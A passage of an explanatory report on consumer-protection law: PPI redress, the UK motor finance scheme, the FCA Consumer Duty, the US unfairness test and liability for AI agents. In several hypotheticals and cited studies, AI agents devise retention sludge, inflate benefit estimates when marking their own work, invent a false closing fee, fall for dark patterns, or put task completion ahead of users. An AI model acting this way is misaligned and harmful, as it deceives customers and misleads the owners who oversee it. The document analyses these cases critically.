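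The prospect of a ban had more effect. Five banking groups, including Barclays, Lloyds and Royal Bank of Scotland, stopped selling single-premium policies at the end of January 2009, around the time of the Commission's final report. Barclays and others appealed against the seven-day rule, arguing that it would inconvenience customers. The Competition Appeal Tribunal agreed with the Commission that competition was weak but told it to reconsider the rule, which the Commission did not confirm until October 2010.

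The banks also challenged how complaints about past sales were to be judged. In 2010 the FSA told firms to apply its broad principles, such as treating customers fairly, as well as its detailed rules. The British Bankers' Association argued in the High Court that a firm that had followed the detailed rules should not owe money for breaching a general principle. On that view, a seller could treat any gap in the rules as permission, although firms do need to know in advance what the law requires. The association lost in April 2011 and did not appeal, and large-scale repayment followed.

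### The Plevin ruling

On November 12, 2014, the Supreme Court ruled for Mrs Plevin. The Consumer Credit Act 1974 lets a court reopen a loan agreement if the relationship between lender and borrower is unfair. The FSA's insurance rules had not required Paragon to disclose the commission, so the company could argue it had done nothing wrong.

The court treated those rules as a minimum standard, so a relationship could be unfair even if the lender had broken no specific duty. Gough Square Chambers' *Plevin v Paragon summary of Supreme Court decision* quotes the reason, a "sufficiently extreme inequality of knowledge and understanding" between the two sides. Lord Sumption, who wrote the judgment, accepted that a borrower would expect the broker to earn something. He set no exact limit, but thought that a commission of nearly 72% was far beyond the point where failing to disclose it became unfair.

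The ruling matters for lawful but harmful selling because a seller could describe the policy accurately, sell it to someone who was able to claim, and still owe money for hiding a fact that would have made most people question the price.

Under the rule the FCA then set for such complaints, firms generally had to treat undisclosed commission above half the premium as unfair and refund the excess with interest. According to Sharecast's *FCA sets later deadline for bank PPI claims*, even people whose mis-selling complaints had failed could be eligible. On a policy like Mrs Plevin's, the excess was about £1,260. A successful mis-selling complaint was worth much more, because the firm had to restore the customer to the position they would have been in without the policy. It had to return the premium and the loan interest on it, about £9,000 in the example, plus interest for the time the customer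 had gone without the money.

### Who got the money back

PPI customers usually had to complain to get redress, the money a firm must pay back to customers it treated wrongly. The FCA set a deadline for complaints of August 29, 2019, and advertised it for two years. Customers made 3.7 million complaints in the first ten months of the campaign and 8.9 million in the last 14 months. Many people with good claims had evidently done nothing until the deadline approached.

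Firms received more than 32.4 million complaints about PPI. The FCA reports that firms paid compensation in over 80% of cases where the customer had held a policy. People with strong cases were more likely to complain, so this does not mean that lenders mis-sold 80% of all policies, but such a high rate is hard to blame on a few careless salespeople.

Claims management companies, which pursue refunds for a share of the payout, handled 45% of full claims in the final months, according to the BBC's *PPI deadline prompted millions of new cases, says regulator*. They also sent 92% of the inquiries about whether someone had ever had a policy, mostly in bulk spreadsheets. In about 1.7 million of the late cases, the person had never had a policy. The other five million or so led to payouts of more than £5 billion.

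Since July 2018, the law had capped these companies' fees for PPI claims at 20% of the payout plus tax. If they charged the maximum and their cases paid out at the average rate, they took about £450 million of that £5 billion. Customers could have complained for free, but many might never have done so if a company hadn't prompted them. With an automatic refund, they would have avoided both the fee and the effort of complaining.

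### Whether repayment deterred

The refunds were a severe penalty, at roughly ten times the premiums customers paid in 2007, and the single-premium policy did not return.

But the cost came very late. The claims deadline was fourteen years after the super-complaint, and some of the sales were much older. A manager who met a PPI target in 2003 could have collected the bonus, changed jobs and retired before the bank repaid the customers. In Beale and colleagues' model, PPI would be an unethical strategy with a very large penalty, but the penalty came too late to affect the sales figures that lenders were using. The FCA later adopted the Consumer Duty, a broader standard meant to prevent such harm before it occurs.

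The car loan market suggests that lenders drew a narrow lesson from PPI. Many of them went on paying car dealers commission without properly telling customers, even after the Plevin ruling. The FCA banned the most harmful type of commission only in January 2021 (Stevenson, 2026, *FCA Confirms Motor Finance Redress Scheme*). Some of these lenders belonged to car manufacturers and had less experience of PPI, but banks account for 57% of the expected cost of redress for the car loans.

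### The motor finance scheme

British car buyers often borrow through the dealer, and the lender pays the dealer a commission. Under a discretionary commission arrangement, the dealer could adjust the customer's interest rate and earned a larger commission by setting it higher. A customer who thought the dealer was finding them a good loan had no reason to suspect this.

In August 2025 the Supreme Court ruled for one of three car buyers who had sued over commission. In that case, as in Plevin, it found the relationship unfair, since the commission came to 55% of the cost of credit. The FCA announced a scheme for the whole market on March 30, 2026. The FCA's *Motor finance redress scheme* (2026) covers loans from April 2007 to November 2024 and treats a loan as unfair if the lender did not adequately disclose any of these:

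- a discretionary commission arrangement
- a commission of at least 39% of the cost of credit and 10% of the loan
- a contract that tied the dealer to the lender

Exceptions include interest-free loans and commissions of no more than £120 before April 2014 or £150 afterwards. Lenders can also try to prove that the customer lost nothing.

Most customers would receive the average of the commission and an estimate of what they overpaid. For loans since April 2014, the estimate assumes that a fair APR would have been 17% lower. Suppose someone borrowed £10,000 over four years at 10.5%, and the dealer earned £700. At a fair rate of about 8.7%, the customer would have saved £375. The average of £375 and £700 is about £540, and the lender would add interest. Caps reduce the payout in about a third of cases.

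Under the motor finance scheme, unlike with PPI, lenders have to find the affected customers themselves. According to Mondaq's *Motor Finance Redress*, they need to write only to people who have complained or may be owed money. The FCA estimates that 12.1 million loans qualify, for an average of £829 each. It expects lenders to pay £7.5 billion in redress and £1.6 billion in administrative costs. It estimates that without a scheme the administrative costs would rise to about £8 billion, more than the redress itself, though the FCA is defending its own plan here.

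Even so, the FCA expects only 75% of eligible customers to take part. Lenders would pay £10 billion if everyone did, so at 75% they would keep about £2.5 billion that they owe customers. A refund without a fine is therefore a limited deterrent, because the firm returns only part of what it owes.

The finance arms of Volkswagen, Mercedes-Benz and Crédit Agricole have challenged the motor finance redress scheme, as has the consumer group Consumer Voice, according to Legal 500's *Motor Finance Update* (2026). The FCA notes that some challengers consider it too generous to customers and others too generous to lenders. In July 2026 the Upper Tribunal suspended the duty to calculate and pay redress, and it will hear the case from February 16 to March 3, 2027.

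In the meantime, Barclays began offering some customers settlements. On November 26, 2026, the FCA admitted that it had misclassified some of the loans behind the 17% figure and asked the bank to pause. Business Quarter's *FCA identifies motor finance calculation errors* (2026) puts the average effect at less than £10 per loan, but the error could delay the hearing.

If the scheme survives without a further appeal, the FCA expects payments to begin in 2027. If the tribunal strikes it down, the FCA warns in *Motor finance scheme partially suspended* that a replacement could delay compensation until 2028 or later, which for a car loan taken out in 2007 would be a wait of more than twenty years.

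## The UK Consumer Duty: judging sellers by customer outcomes

Lenders that mis-sold PPI could often point to a detailed rule they had followed. The Consumer Duty, adopted after that scandal, weakens this defense because the FCA now judges financial firms by how their customers fare. Mondaq's *New FCA Principle 12 Consumer Duty* quotes the central rule, that a firm "must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers". According to RegAlert's *PS22/9*, the Duty took effect on July 31, 2023, for products that firms still sold or renewed, and a year later for closed ones, such as a pension plan that no longer accepts new members. It covers banks, insurers, lenders and other FCA-regulated firms, but not ticket sites, games or ordinary shops.

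### Three rules and four outcomes

Under the FCA's *PRIN 2A The Consumer Duty*, a firm must do three things:

- "act in good faith towards retail customers"
- "avoid causing foreseeable harm to retail customers"
- "enable and support retail customers to pursue their financial objectives"

The FCA says a firm acts in bad faith if it exploits customers' "emotions or behavioural biases" to mislead them or create demand. A firm also acts in bad faith if it takes advantage of a customer's vulnerability in a way likely to harm them, or does a task faster when speed benefits the firm than when it benefits the customer. A firm can do any of these things without making a false statement, so a lender could break the rule with a fourth loan offer that was entirely truthful.

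A firm may still seek a profit. It does not have to put customers' interests before its own, as a trustee would, or prevent all harm. A borrower who stops paying a mortgage may lose the house, but the lender does not break the rule if it reasonably believed the borrower understood and accepted this risk.

More detailed rules cover four outcomes. A product must suit the group of customers the firm designed it for (products and services). The price must be reasonable relative to the benefits, and a firm may not assume that a price is fair just because customers are willing to pay it (price and value). The firm must communicate in a way customers are likely to understand (understanding). Customers must be able to use the product, complain, switch or leave without unreasonable barriers (support).

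The Duty requires a firm to find out how its pages affect customers, whereas a regulator can enforce a ban on preselected boxes by looking at the page. Where appropriate, the firm must test messages before sending them and then monitor the response. It must also check whether any group is faring worse than other customers with the same product and, if so, find the cause and act on it. At least once a year, the firm's board must review the results and confirm whether it is satisfied that the firm is complying.

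Comparing groups of customers matters because an average can hide harm to a minority, as it did with the chatbot that gave bad advice only to susceptible users. Complaints also don't capture every problem. The FCA's *FG22/5 Final non-Handbook Guidance for firms on the Consumer Duty* (2022) cites a survey in which 18.6% of bank and building society customers who had a problem did not report it.

A firm that discovers it has caused foreseeable harm must investigate and, where appropriate, offer redress even if nobody has complained.

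### Sludge and a savings account that is hard to close

Sludge is needless friction that deters customers from doing something in their own interest, such as switching banks or making a claim. The FCA expects firms to make leaving at least as easy as joining. For example, a bank should not normally make a customer who opened an account online visit a branch to close it.

Suppose a bank lets people open an online savings account in three screens. The account pays 1.5% interest, while competitors pay 4.5%. The bank asks an AI agent to reduce the number of customers who leave, and the agent proposes a longer process for closing the account. Customers would have to discuss their reasons for leaving in a chat, read a page about the bank's other accounts, wait 24 hours and then confirm.

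In a trial, 1,000 customers start closing their accounts by the old route and another 1,000 by the new one. On the old route 50 give up, and on the new one 250 do. The agent reports 200 saved customers. If each of them has £5,000 in the account and would have moved it to a competitor, they each lose about £150 a year in interest.

| Rule or outcome | How the longer route fares |
|---|---|
| Good faith | The bank makes leaving slow and joining quick, which benefits only the bank |
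| Foreseeable harm | The trial has shown the bank how many customers give up, and it can calculate what they lose |
| Supporting objectives | Customers want to earn more interest, and the route gets in their way |
| Products and services | Of 100 customers with a recorded vulnerability, 45 give up, compared with 205 of the other 900 |
| Price and value | The rate and fees are unchanged, but an account that is hard to leave is worth less to the customer |
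| Understanding | Some customers may think they closed the account before the 24-hour wait |
| Support | Leaving takes a chat and a day's wait, while joining takes three screens |

The price and value objection is the weakest, and the others overlap. The comparison of vulnerable customers with the rest is especially damaging, because 5% of each group gave up when using the old route, compared with 45% of vulnerable customers and about 23% of the rest on the new one.

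The trial result that made the route attractive to the agent is therefore evidence against it. In a similar example in the FCA's guidance, a firm raises the interest rate on a savings account but pays the higher rate only to customers who log in and find a discreet button, because it knows many won't. The FCA says the firm should have treated this knowledge as a reason to simplify the process.

Some extra steps help customers. The FCA uses the term "appropriate friction" for steps such as a fraud check, or a screen telling a customer that closing the account on Monday would forfeit a bonus due on Friday. The bank may also make customers an offer to stay, if they can easily refuse it. In its guidance, the FCA warns that marketing teams can focus too much on reducing the number of clicks needed to buy, so the Duty may require firms to make buying slower as well as leaving faster.

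The bank could give its agent a test based on these rules. For each step it adds, the agent would have to name a benefit to the customer and predict how many people will give up. If the step earns money only because people give up, the agent would have to remove it. The Duty would still apply if the bank bought the agent from another company, because a firm remains responsible for customer support that it outsources.

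### What the FCA has enforced

The FCA's *Enforcement Watch 2* (2026), a newsletter published in July, lists 11 open investigations into possible breaches of the Duty but no fine for breaking it. The FCA opened the first investigation in August 2024, after telling firms it would give them time to adapt. It has also commissioned about 30 expert reviews of firms, and these reviews refer to the Duty. It intervened 382 times in the last financial year, but that figure is not limited to the Duty.

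In one case, the FCA intervened with a platform for contracts for difference, which are high-risk bets on price movements. The platform accepted customers introduced by two unauthorized firms whose training and software gave investors a false sense of their likely returns. The FCA was concerned that the platform was exploiting customers' biases to create demand, and the platform stopped accepting these introductions.

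Two of the investigations involve companies that pursue motor finance claims for customers. The FCA is examining whether one pressured people to sign up, and whether the other signed people up without their consent, sometimes with forged signatures. It has not yet made findings in either case.

Linklaters' *FCA enforcement of the Consumer Duty* called the regulator "somewhat coy" about enforcing the rules. A firm that cared only about fines would have had little to fear so far. But the FCA has stopped firms from taking new customers or charging fees, which can cost a business more than a fine.

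The benefits to customers are harder to establish. The FCA expects about 270,000 motorists to receive £200 million, or roughly £740 each, after it reviewed how insurers valued their vehicles. The FCA lists this review among cases where it used the Duty "or rules that work alongside it", so the payments may not result from the Duty alone.

In its consultation paper *Consumer Duty* (2026), the FCA credits the Duty with helping to raise rates on easy access savings, and estimates that the higher rates have given customers an extra £4 billion a year in interest. The estimate depends on what banks would have paid without the Duty, which nobody can observe. The FCA also wrote the rule, so both this estimate and its promised review of how the Duty works in practice are assessments of its own policy.

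Many savers have yet to benefit. In *The Mills Review*, a report on AI for the FCA's board, Mills (2026) puts the amount still in low-interest accounts at £300 billion. An extra percentage point of interest on that sum would earn savers £3 billion a year.

### Vagueness, hindsight and the right to sue

Grant Thornton's *A guide to the FCA new Consumer Duty* (2022) warned that firms would need early clarity on what counts as a "good outcome", because the idea is subjective. To judge this, the FCA asks what a prudent firm selling the same product would reasonably do, and it publishes examples of good and poor practice. It deliberately sets no general limit on how long a customer should wait on the phone or how long a call should last. An honest bank therefore cannot always know in advance whether adding another screen would be excessive.

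A list of banned acts would be more predictable than a general duty but easier to evade. An agent that searched thousands of page designs would be good at finding harmful ones the list doesn't ban. The best arrangement is probably to ban the most common tricks outright and apply a general duty to the rest.

Firms also worry that the FCA will judge old decisions with hindsight. The rules protect a firm that has no further relationship with a customer after a sale, since it need not prevent harm that "only later becomes foreseeable". A bank that holds someone's savings gets less protection because it must respond when new evidence of harm appears, though it need not have predicted that evidence years earlier.

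Customers cannot sue a firm simply for breaching the Duty, because the FCA chose not to give them that right. They can instead complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free to use and can order firms to pay compensation. In one case described in the July newsletter, an advice firm agreed to buy back shares it had sold to clients, in line with an ombudsman decision in favor of one of them.

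For customers who know they have lost money, the ombudsman is a reasonable substitute. Someone who gave up on closing a savings account may never think of it as a loss, let alone complain. The Duty works for these customers only if the bank monitors customer outcomes honestly or the FCA checks them.

### Cost and the changes of 2025 and 2026

The FCA accepts part of the objection about cost. Its 2026 consultation paper acknowledges that some firms have applied the Duty more widely than the FCA intended, particularly in wholesale markets, where financial firms deal mainly with one another. In some cases this caused "unnecessary cost, complexity and uncertainty" without clear benefits for consumers. The FCA also thinks some reports to boards are disproportionate.

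The first changes were small. An amendment in December 2025 exempted bespoke insurance contracts from the Duty's product rules. In February 2026 the FCA suggested ways for smaller firms to meet the requirement for an annual board report, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA updates Consumer Duty board reports webpage* (2026). The FCA also accepts that small firms can monitor fewer indicators if they can show how they find and address harm, as Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA good and poor practice examples in relation to monitoring consumer outcomes* (2026) explains.

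The June 2026 proposals go further. They would exclude most business with customers who live outside the UK from the Duty, clarify which wholesale activities it covers, let firms that work together on a product rely more on one another's checks, and reduce some monitoring and reporting. The consultation closed on September 18, and the FCA expects to make any new rules in early 2027. Under these changes, the longer closing route would still be unacceptable for a British bank's savings customers.

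### AI agents under the Duty

Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* reports that the FCA does not plan a separate rulebook for AI but expects to publish examples of good and poor practice later in 2026. The FCA's board commissioned the review from Sheldon Mills, an executive director, who concluded that the existing framework, including the Duty, "remains sound". Mills helped create the Duty, so he was partly judging his own work. Respondents to the review also wanted clearer guidance rather than a new system.

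MPs on the Treasury Committee have been more critical. They warned in January 2026 that financial regulators' approach to AI was exposing the public to potentially serious harm, according to Computer Weekly's *UK regulator publishes ‘landmark’ AI review*.

Mills describes a range of human roles, from an operator who uses AI as a tool to an observer who only monitors what the AI does within agreed limits. A bank employee who had to approve the closing route could reject it, but if the agent could launch it without approval, the bank might discover the problem only through monitoring, after customers had already lost interest payments.

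The review also warns that AI could enable "personalised manipulation" and exploit vulnerable customers. Personalization would make the Duty's testing requirements harder to meet, because a bank can test a closing page before launch but can't test every conversation an agent might tailor to a customer. The bank would instead have to test the agent on many simulated customers, and repeat the tests whenever the model changed.

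The Duty has a larger gap in its coverage of general-purpose assistants. Mills reports that about 26% of people trust tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice, but that few realize the formal routes to compensation will not apply. The Duty would cover a bank's own agent that talked a customer out of moving their savings, but might not cover a general assistant that gave the same advice.

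Mills recommends that the FCA adapt the boundary of what it regulates and use AI to look for harmful patterns across firms. The FCA's board and executives will decide whether to do so. In *Report issued by the Mills Review*, A&O Shearman expects the FCA to review the boundary within three to six months.

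## The American unfairness test, in court and as a check an AI agent could run

The American ban on unfair practices covers most businesses, unlike the UK's Consumer Duty, which covers only financial firms. The American test is also short enough for an AI agent to apply before it acts.

The *Federal Trade Commission Act* (U.S. Congress, 1914) prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Section 5(n), which Congress added in 1994 and lawyers cite as 15 U.S.C. 45(n), lets the FTC call a practice unfair only if it meets three conditions:

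- it "causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers"
- the injury is "not reasonably avoidable by consumers themselves"
- the injury is "not outweighed by countervailing benefits to consumers or to competition"

The conditions come from a policy statement that the FTC sent to two senators in 1980. Since 1964 the agency had also considered whether a practice violated public policy or was immoral or unscrupulous. In the statement it dropped the moral question, because immoral or unscrupulous conduct nearly always injured consumers or violated public policy. Congress later limited the agency to using public policy as supporting evidence. A seller can therefore behave badly without breaking this rule if nobody suffers a substantial injury.

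### How courts apply the three conditions

The FTC ignores trivial and speculative harm, but it treats a small harm to many people as substantial. A shop that wrongly takes $5 from each of a million customers causes $5 million of injury, even if hardly anyone complains. In the 1980s the pest control company Orkin raised the annual fee on more than 200,000 contracts that had promised a fixed fee. The increases brought in over $7 million in four years, or roughly $35 per contract. In 1988 a federal appeals court agreed that the injury was substantial.

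The FTC normally expects customers to avoid bad deals themselves, and steps in when a seller creates or exploits an obstacle to free choice. Its 1980 statement cites salesmen who took furnaces apart and refused to reassemble them until the owners agreed to buy parts or services. It also mentions false cures sold to people with cancer. In theory, customers could avoid almost any injury by hiring experts to test every product, but the FTC accepts that this would usually cost too much.

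In a 2016 ruling against Amazon, Judge John Coughenour applied all three conditions to purchases inside apps. Children playing free games on Amazon's devices could spend real money without a parent's password. Coughenour ruled for the FTC without a trial and counted the time parents spent seeking refunds as part of the injury. Amazon argued that parents could have used parental controls or asked for refunds, but Coughenour thought people who had downloaded a "free" game had little reason to expect charges. Amazon could have asked for consent and kept the benefits of the app store, so those benefits could not justify charging without consent. The case ended in 2017 with refunds available for more than $70 million in charges.

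Courts are less likely to find a practice unfair when the person who clicked is also the person who paid. In *Davis v. HSBC* (2012), a man applied online for a credit card, skipped the terms and later found that he owed an annual fee. A federal appeals court applied the same three conditions to his claim under California law and held that he could reasonably have avoided the fee, because the terms disclosed it and he could still have canceled the card.

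### Deception, abusiveness and the European test

Three other standards cover much of the same conduct but do not require proof of substantial injury.

| Standard | Where it applies | What makes a practice unlawful |
|---|---|---|
| Unfairness | Most American businesses | Substantial injury that customers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh |
| Deception | Most American businesses | A claim or omission likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to the choice |
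| Abusiveness | American consumer finance | Interfering with a customer's understanding of the terms, or taking unreasonable advantage of their lack of understanding, their inability to protect themselves or their reasonable reliance on the firm |
| Unfair commercial practices | Businesses selling to consumers in the EU | Falling short of professional diligence in a way likely to distort the average consumer's economic behavior |

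A false countdown is deceptive even if every buyer is happy with the product. The abusiveness standard, created by the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, is useful when the seller said nothing false. It could apply to a lender's chat assistant that gained a borrower's trust and then used that trust to sell an unsuitable loan. The CFPB relied on both unfairness and abusiveness in its 2016 order against Wells Fargo.

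According to Legal 500's *The EU Draft Digital Fairness Act* (2026), European law adjusts its test when a trader could foresee that a practice would mainly affect a vulnerable group. The test is then the practice's effect on an average member of that group.

On November 11, 2026, the European Commission proposed to replace the directive behind this test with the Digital Fairness Act, which would apply directly in all 27 member states. The act would ban online interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. An annex lists designs that are always unfair, including false scarcity claims and preselected extras. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the Commission itself could add to this list and fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover in the largest cross-border cases.

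The proposal also states that vulnerability can result from someone's circumstances as well as from age or disability. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome this change. It would help a customer who has just lost a job or a relative, provided the misfortune is serious enough to impair their judgment.

The Commission estimates that manipulative practices cost EU consumers €10.3 billion a year, according to TechCentral.ie's *EU unveils Digital Fairness Act to curb manipulative online sales tactics*. That is about €23 per resident, too little for most people to sue over. The new rules are not law yet. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must first agree on a text, which would apply 12 months after it enters into force.

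### Running the test on four tactics

To use the American test, an agent would compare a page containing the tactic with the same page without it. It could estimate the net injury as

D = n × (p − v) − b,

where *n* is the number of additional people who pay because of the tactic, *p* is what each of them pays, *v* is what the purchase is worth to them, and *b* is any benefit the tactic brings to other customers. The seller's profit does not count as a benefit, except to the extent that competition passes it on in lower prices.

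A randomized trial can measure *n*. To estimate *v*, the agent could offer a random sample of buyers a full refund with free returns. Anyone who accepts probably values the product at less than its price. Avoidability does not fit into the formula and needs a separate judgment. The law sets no figure for "substantial", so the owner in the invented examples below has chosen a threshold of $10,000.

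| Tactic | Estimated injury | Could customers reasonably avoid it? | Benefits to customers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False countdown | 6,000 additional orders × $20 = $120,000 | No, they cannot see that the deadline is false | None | Unfair, and deceptive |
| Preselected insurance | 30,000 additional policies × $10 = $300,000 | Probably not, since many overlook the box | Some claims, already deducted | Probably unfair |
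| One retention offer | 100 people × $16 = $1,600 | Yes, by clicking "Cancel" | 1,400 people keep a service they want for less | Fair |
| Silence before a free trial ends | 15,000 people × $24 = $360,000 | Perhaps, if the sign-up page was clear | None | Uncertain |

The 6,000 additional orders from the false countdown come from the earlier example of a shop with a million visitors. The agent assumes these buyers value the goods at $20 less than they paid. In practice, it should reject the countdown as deceptive before estimating anything, because a trial would expose thousands of people to a false claim.

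**Preselected insurance.** An airline sells tickets to 100,000 people. If the box for a $15 insurance policy is already ticked, 40,000 buy it, compared with 10,000 if the box is empty. The policy pays out $5 on average, so the 30,000 additional buyers lose an average of $10 each. The airline could cite *Davis* and argue that anyone can untick a box. But three-quarters of the buyers would not have ticked the box themselves, which suggests many of them never made a decision. The FTC's case against Hopper over preselected charges suggests the agency would object. Since 2014, EU law has barred sellers from treating a preset option as consent to extra payments.

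Suppose an agent offers a discount to 10,000 customers who try to cancel a $12 monthly subscription, and 1,500 agree to stay for $8. Later, 100 of them say they had meant to leave, and each has paid for two unwanted months. The other 1,400 together save $5,600 a month. The offer easily passes the unfairness test because the cancel button is as prominent as the offer. The agent should repeat the calculation before adding a second or third offer, since more of the people who accept later offers may have given up trying to leave. Wording would matter more in Europe, where the proposed list covers shaming. Lewis Silkin's *European Commission Publishes Long-awaited Digital Fairness Act* (2026) gives wording as mild as "We're sad to see you go" as an example.

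**Silence before a free trial ends.** A streaming service reminds a random half of its trial users that payments will soon start. Of those reminded, 45% stay, compared with 60% of the rest. If the service reminded nobody, 15,000 of every 100,000 trial users would pay for a service they would have canceled if reminded. Suppose each pays for two unused months at $12 a month.

A careful customer could have put the date in a calendar, so an American court might find the injury avoidable. The service could prevent the same loss with an email that costs almost nothing, but the test covers only what customers could do. California requires a reminder when a free trial lasts longer than 31 days. The European proposal goes further by requiring the customer's express agreement before a trial becomes a paid contract, according to Legal 500's *Dark Patterns, Free Trials And Cancel Buttons* (2026).

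### When the agent marks its own work

An agent scored on profit has an incentive to choose figures that make its sales look harmless. In the insurance example, the estimated injury disappears if the agent values the policy at $15 instead of $5, perhaps by adding $10 for "peace of mind". No sales data would contradict the higher value. The agent could do this without deliberately lying. The chatbot in Williams and colleagues' experiment produced similar justifications for its harmful advice.

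The owner could reduce this risk by counting only benefits that customers have demonstrated, for instance by buying the insurance when the box starts unticked. A second model with no sales target could make the estimates, though it might make the same mistakes as the first. The seller should also bear the burden of proof, so that an unsupported benefit counts as zero.

Such estimates could become evidence. Under the European proposal, a court or regulator could require a business to show how a design works and affects consumers, and could hold a refusal against the business. An owner might therefore prefer not to keep records, but without them it could not show that it had checked the tactic.

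Penalties alone would not correct the agent's figures, because civil penalties under the Federal Trade Commission Act generally apply to breaches of a specific rule or an earlier order. A first breach of the general ban on unfair practices usually leads only to an order to stop.

### AI shoppers that miss the trick

The avoidability condition assumes that someone is paying attention, and increasingly that may be an AI agent shopping for a customer. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) tested six such agents on 700 web tasks, such as buying a cheap bouquet, each with one dark pattern that a careful user could avoid. The researchers generated 600 of the tasks and took the other 100 from real websites. They also gave tasks to 200 people, without warning them about the dark patterns.

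| Share of attempts in which the dark pattern worked | AI agents, range | People |
|---|---|---|
| All generated tasks | 59.6–78.5% | 31.0% |
| Tasks from real websites | 55.0–71.4% | 33.4% |
| Sneaking, such as preselected extras (generated) | 50.0–86.2% | 54.5% |
| Urgency, such as countdowns (generated) | 50.0–87.5% | 22.7% |
| Claims about what other buyers do (generated) | 60.0–94.1% | 17.7% |
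| Obstruction (generated) | 85.7–100% | 44.0% |

The agents completed nearly every generated task once the researchers removed the dark patterns, so the patterns caused the failures. People fell for sneaking more than half the time, which makes it hard to argue that an ordinary buyer can reasonably avoid a preselected charge.

More capable agents were no better at resisting dark patterns. In one family of models, the patterns succeeded 38.5% of the time against the smallest model and 73.7% against the largest. Letting a Gemini model reason for longer had a similar effect. It dismissed an urgent pop-up for an air fryer as "classic marketing" when it reasoned only a little. When it reasoned for longer, it closed the pop-up but later took it as a sign that the product was good, and bought it.

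Cuvin and colleagues conclude that greater capability makes agents more vulnerable, but weaker agents may be tricked less often partly because they fail before the trick can work. The smallest model neither completed the task nor triggered the trick in about half of its attempts. The agents also date from 2025, and newer ones may be less vulnerable. Instructions describing dark patterns cut the patterns' success by an average of 12%, and a second model that pointed them out cut it by 28.6%.

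An agent can also notice a trick and accept it anyway. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested six agents on 16 dark patterns and found that the agents often put finishing the task ahead of protecting the user. Human supervision helped, but it was tiring and tended to narrow people's attention.

Sellers could argue that an agent's click is the customer's click, and that a customer who wants to avoid hidden extras can shop in person. That argument is weak if the seller knows agents miss tricks that people notice, because the customer never sees the page. It is stronger if the customer told the agent to buy without asking.

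Under the European proposal, customers would have to choose on first use whether to confirm every purchase, only some or none, according to William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026). If a merchant paid the agent's provider, the agent would have to disclose the payment and ask for confirmation whatever the customer had chosen. Confirmation protects the customer only if the agent lists the insurance separately instead of showing one total.

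A seller's agent should include AI shoppers in its estimates of injury. Suppose a fifth of the airline's 100,000 customers use AI shoppers, which keep the preselected insurance 70% of the time instead of 40%. The airline then sells another 6,000 unwanted policies, and the estimated injury rises by $60,000.

### Manipulation that costs no money

The American test is less suited to manipulation that takes up people's time or distresses them. The FTC's 1980 statement says that emotional harm will not ordinarily make a practice unfair, though it allows for extreme cases and compares them to harassing late-night calls from debt collectors. A companion app that keeps someone talking for another minute after they say goodbye may therefore cause no injury that counts under the test.

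The FTC has sometimes taken a broader view. In one of its 2022 cases against Epic Games, it alleged that turning on voice and text chat by default in *Fortnite* was unfair to children and teenagers because it exposed them to bullying and harassment by strangers. The case settled, so no court decided whether the theory was sound.

European law might apply to the companion app more easily. As Sibony and colleagues note, the proposal treats continuing to use a service as a transactional decision, so a plea that distorts that decision could be unfair even if the user pays nothing. Adults could also switch off features that simulate a relationship to encourage continued use.

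### Building legal tests into agents

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that developers should design agents to refuse orders to break important laws, much as a human employee may refuse them. This is fairly simple when a law clearly prohibits an act, but a standard such as "reasonably avoidable" also requires the agent to predict how a court would apply it to new facts.

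Some evidence suggests that models can learn such standards. In *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (2023), John Nay tested whether models could recognize a breach of fiduciary duty, the duty to put someone else's interests first. A 2020 model was right 27% of the time, and a later one was right 78% of the time. Current models would probably score higher, but recognizing a breach in a finished case is easier than refusing a profitable tactic when the agent supplies the facts.

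A practical design would have the agent check the easiest rules first. It would reject false claims and preselected charges, apply the unfairness test to anything left, and refer uncertain results to a person. Of the four tactics above, only saying nothing before the free trial ends would need a person's decision.

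## Who is liable when an AI agent devises the tactic

Suppose an online fitness company charges £15 a month and lets an AI agent handle cancellations. The owner's only instruction is to raise renewals. The agent starts telling customers that they must pay a £45 "account closing fee" to leave. The contract contains no such fee, and the agent waives it for anyone who objects, so no payment appears in the accounts. Over twelve weeks, 10,000 people ask to cancel, and the agent mentions the fee to 4,000 of them. As a result, 2,000 people stay who would otherwise have left. Each pays for four more months, which brings the company £120,000.

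Nobody at the company thought of the lie or knew about it. Models have behaved similarly in simulations. According to Boles, agents in Soltes and Jung's vending machine experiment invented corporate policies to avoid processing returns. AI has no legal personality in English law, as Pinsent Masons notes, so customers cannot sue the agent and need a person or company to hold responsible.

### The British rule for AI agents

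Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, giving customers false information is unlawful if it is likely to change an average consumer's decision. Such decisions include whether to keep a product and whether to use a right under a contract, so the act covers false statements made to customers who are trying to leave as well as those in advertisements. This rule applies regardless of what the company knew.

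The act applies to what a "trader" does, either personally or through another person. An AI agent is not a person, so the company might argue that the lie was nobody's act. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), published on March 9, leaves little room for this. It holds a business responsible for an AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. It also explains what the business should do:

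- train the agent to respect customers' rights and to avoid misleading them, including by leaving things out
- test the agent and fix any problems before using it
- monitor it, with someone suitably experienced regularly reading its conversations
- correct it quickly if something goes wrong, especially if it deals with many people or with vulnerable customers

The fitness company did none of this, but testing alone might not have helped. The CMA mentions A/B tests as one method, and a test that counted only renewals would have made the false fee look successful. Comparing every charge the agent mentioned with the company's price list would have been a better check, and would probably have exposed the fee on the first day.

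The guidance is not binding, and a court could interpret the act differently. But companies have good reason to follow the CMA's interpretation, because the CMA can fine them up to 10% of their worldwide turnover without going to court. If the fitness company's turnover is £20 million, the maximum fine would be £2 million, nearly 17 times what the lie brought in.

### *Moffatt v. Air Canada* and the chatbot defense

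The best-known case about a chatbot's false statement involved a much smaller sum. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt needed to fly to Toronto after a grandmother's death. Air Canada's chatbot said that customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already traveled. But the airline did not give the discount after travel, and it refused a refund.

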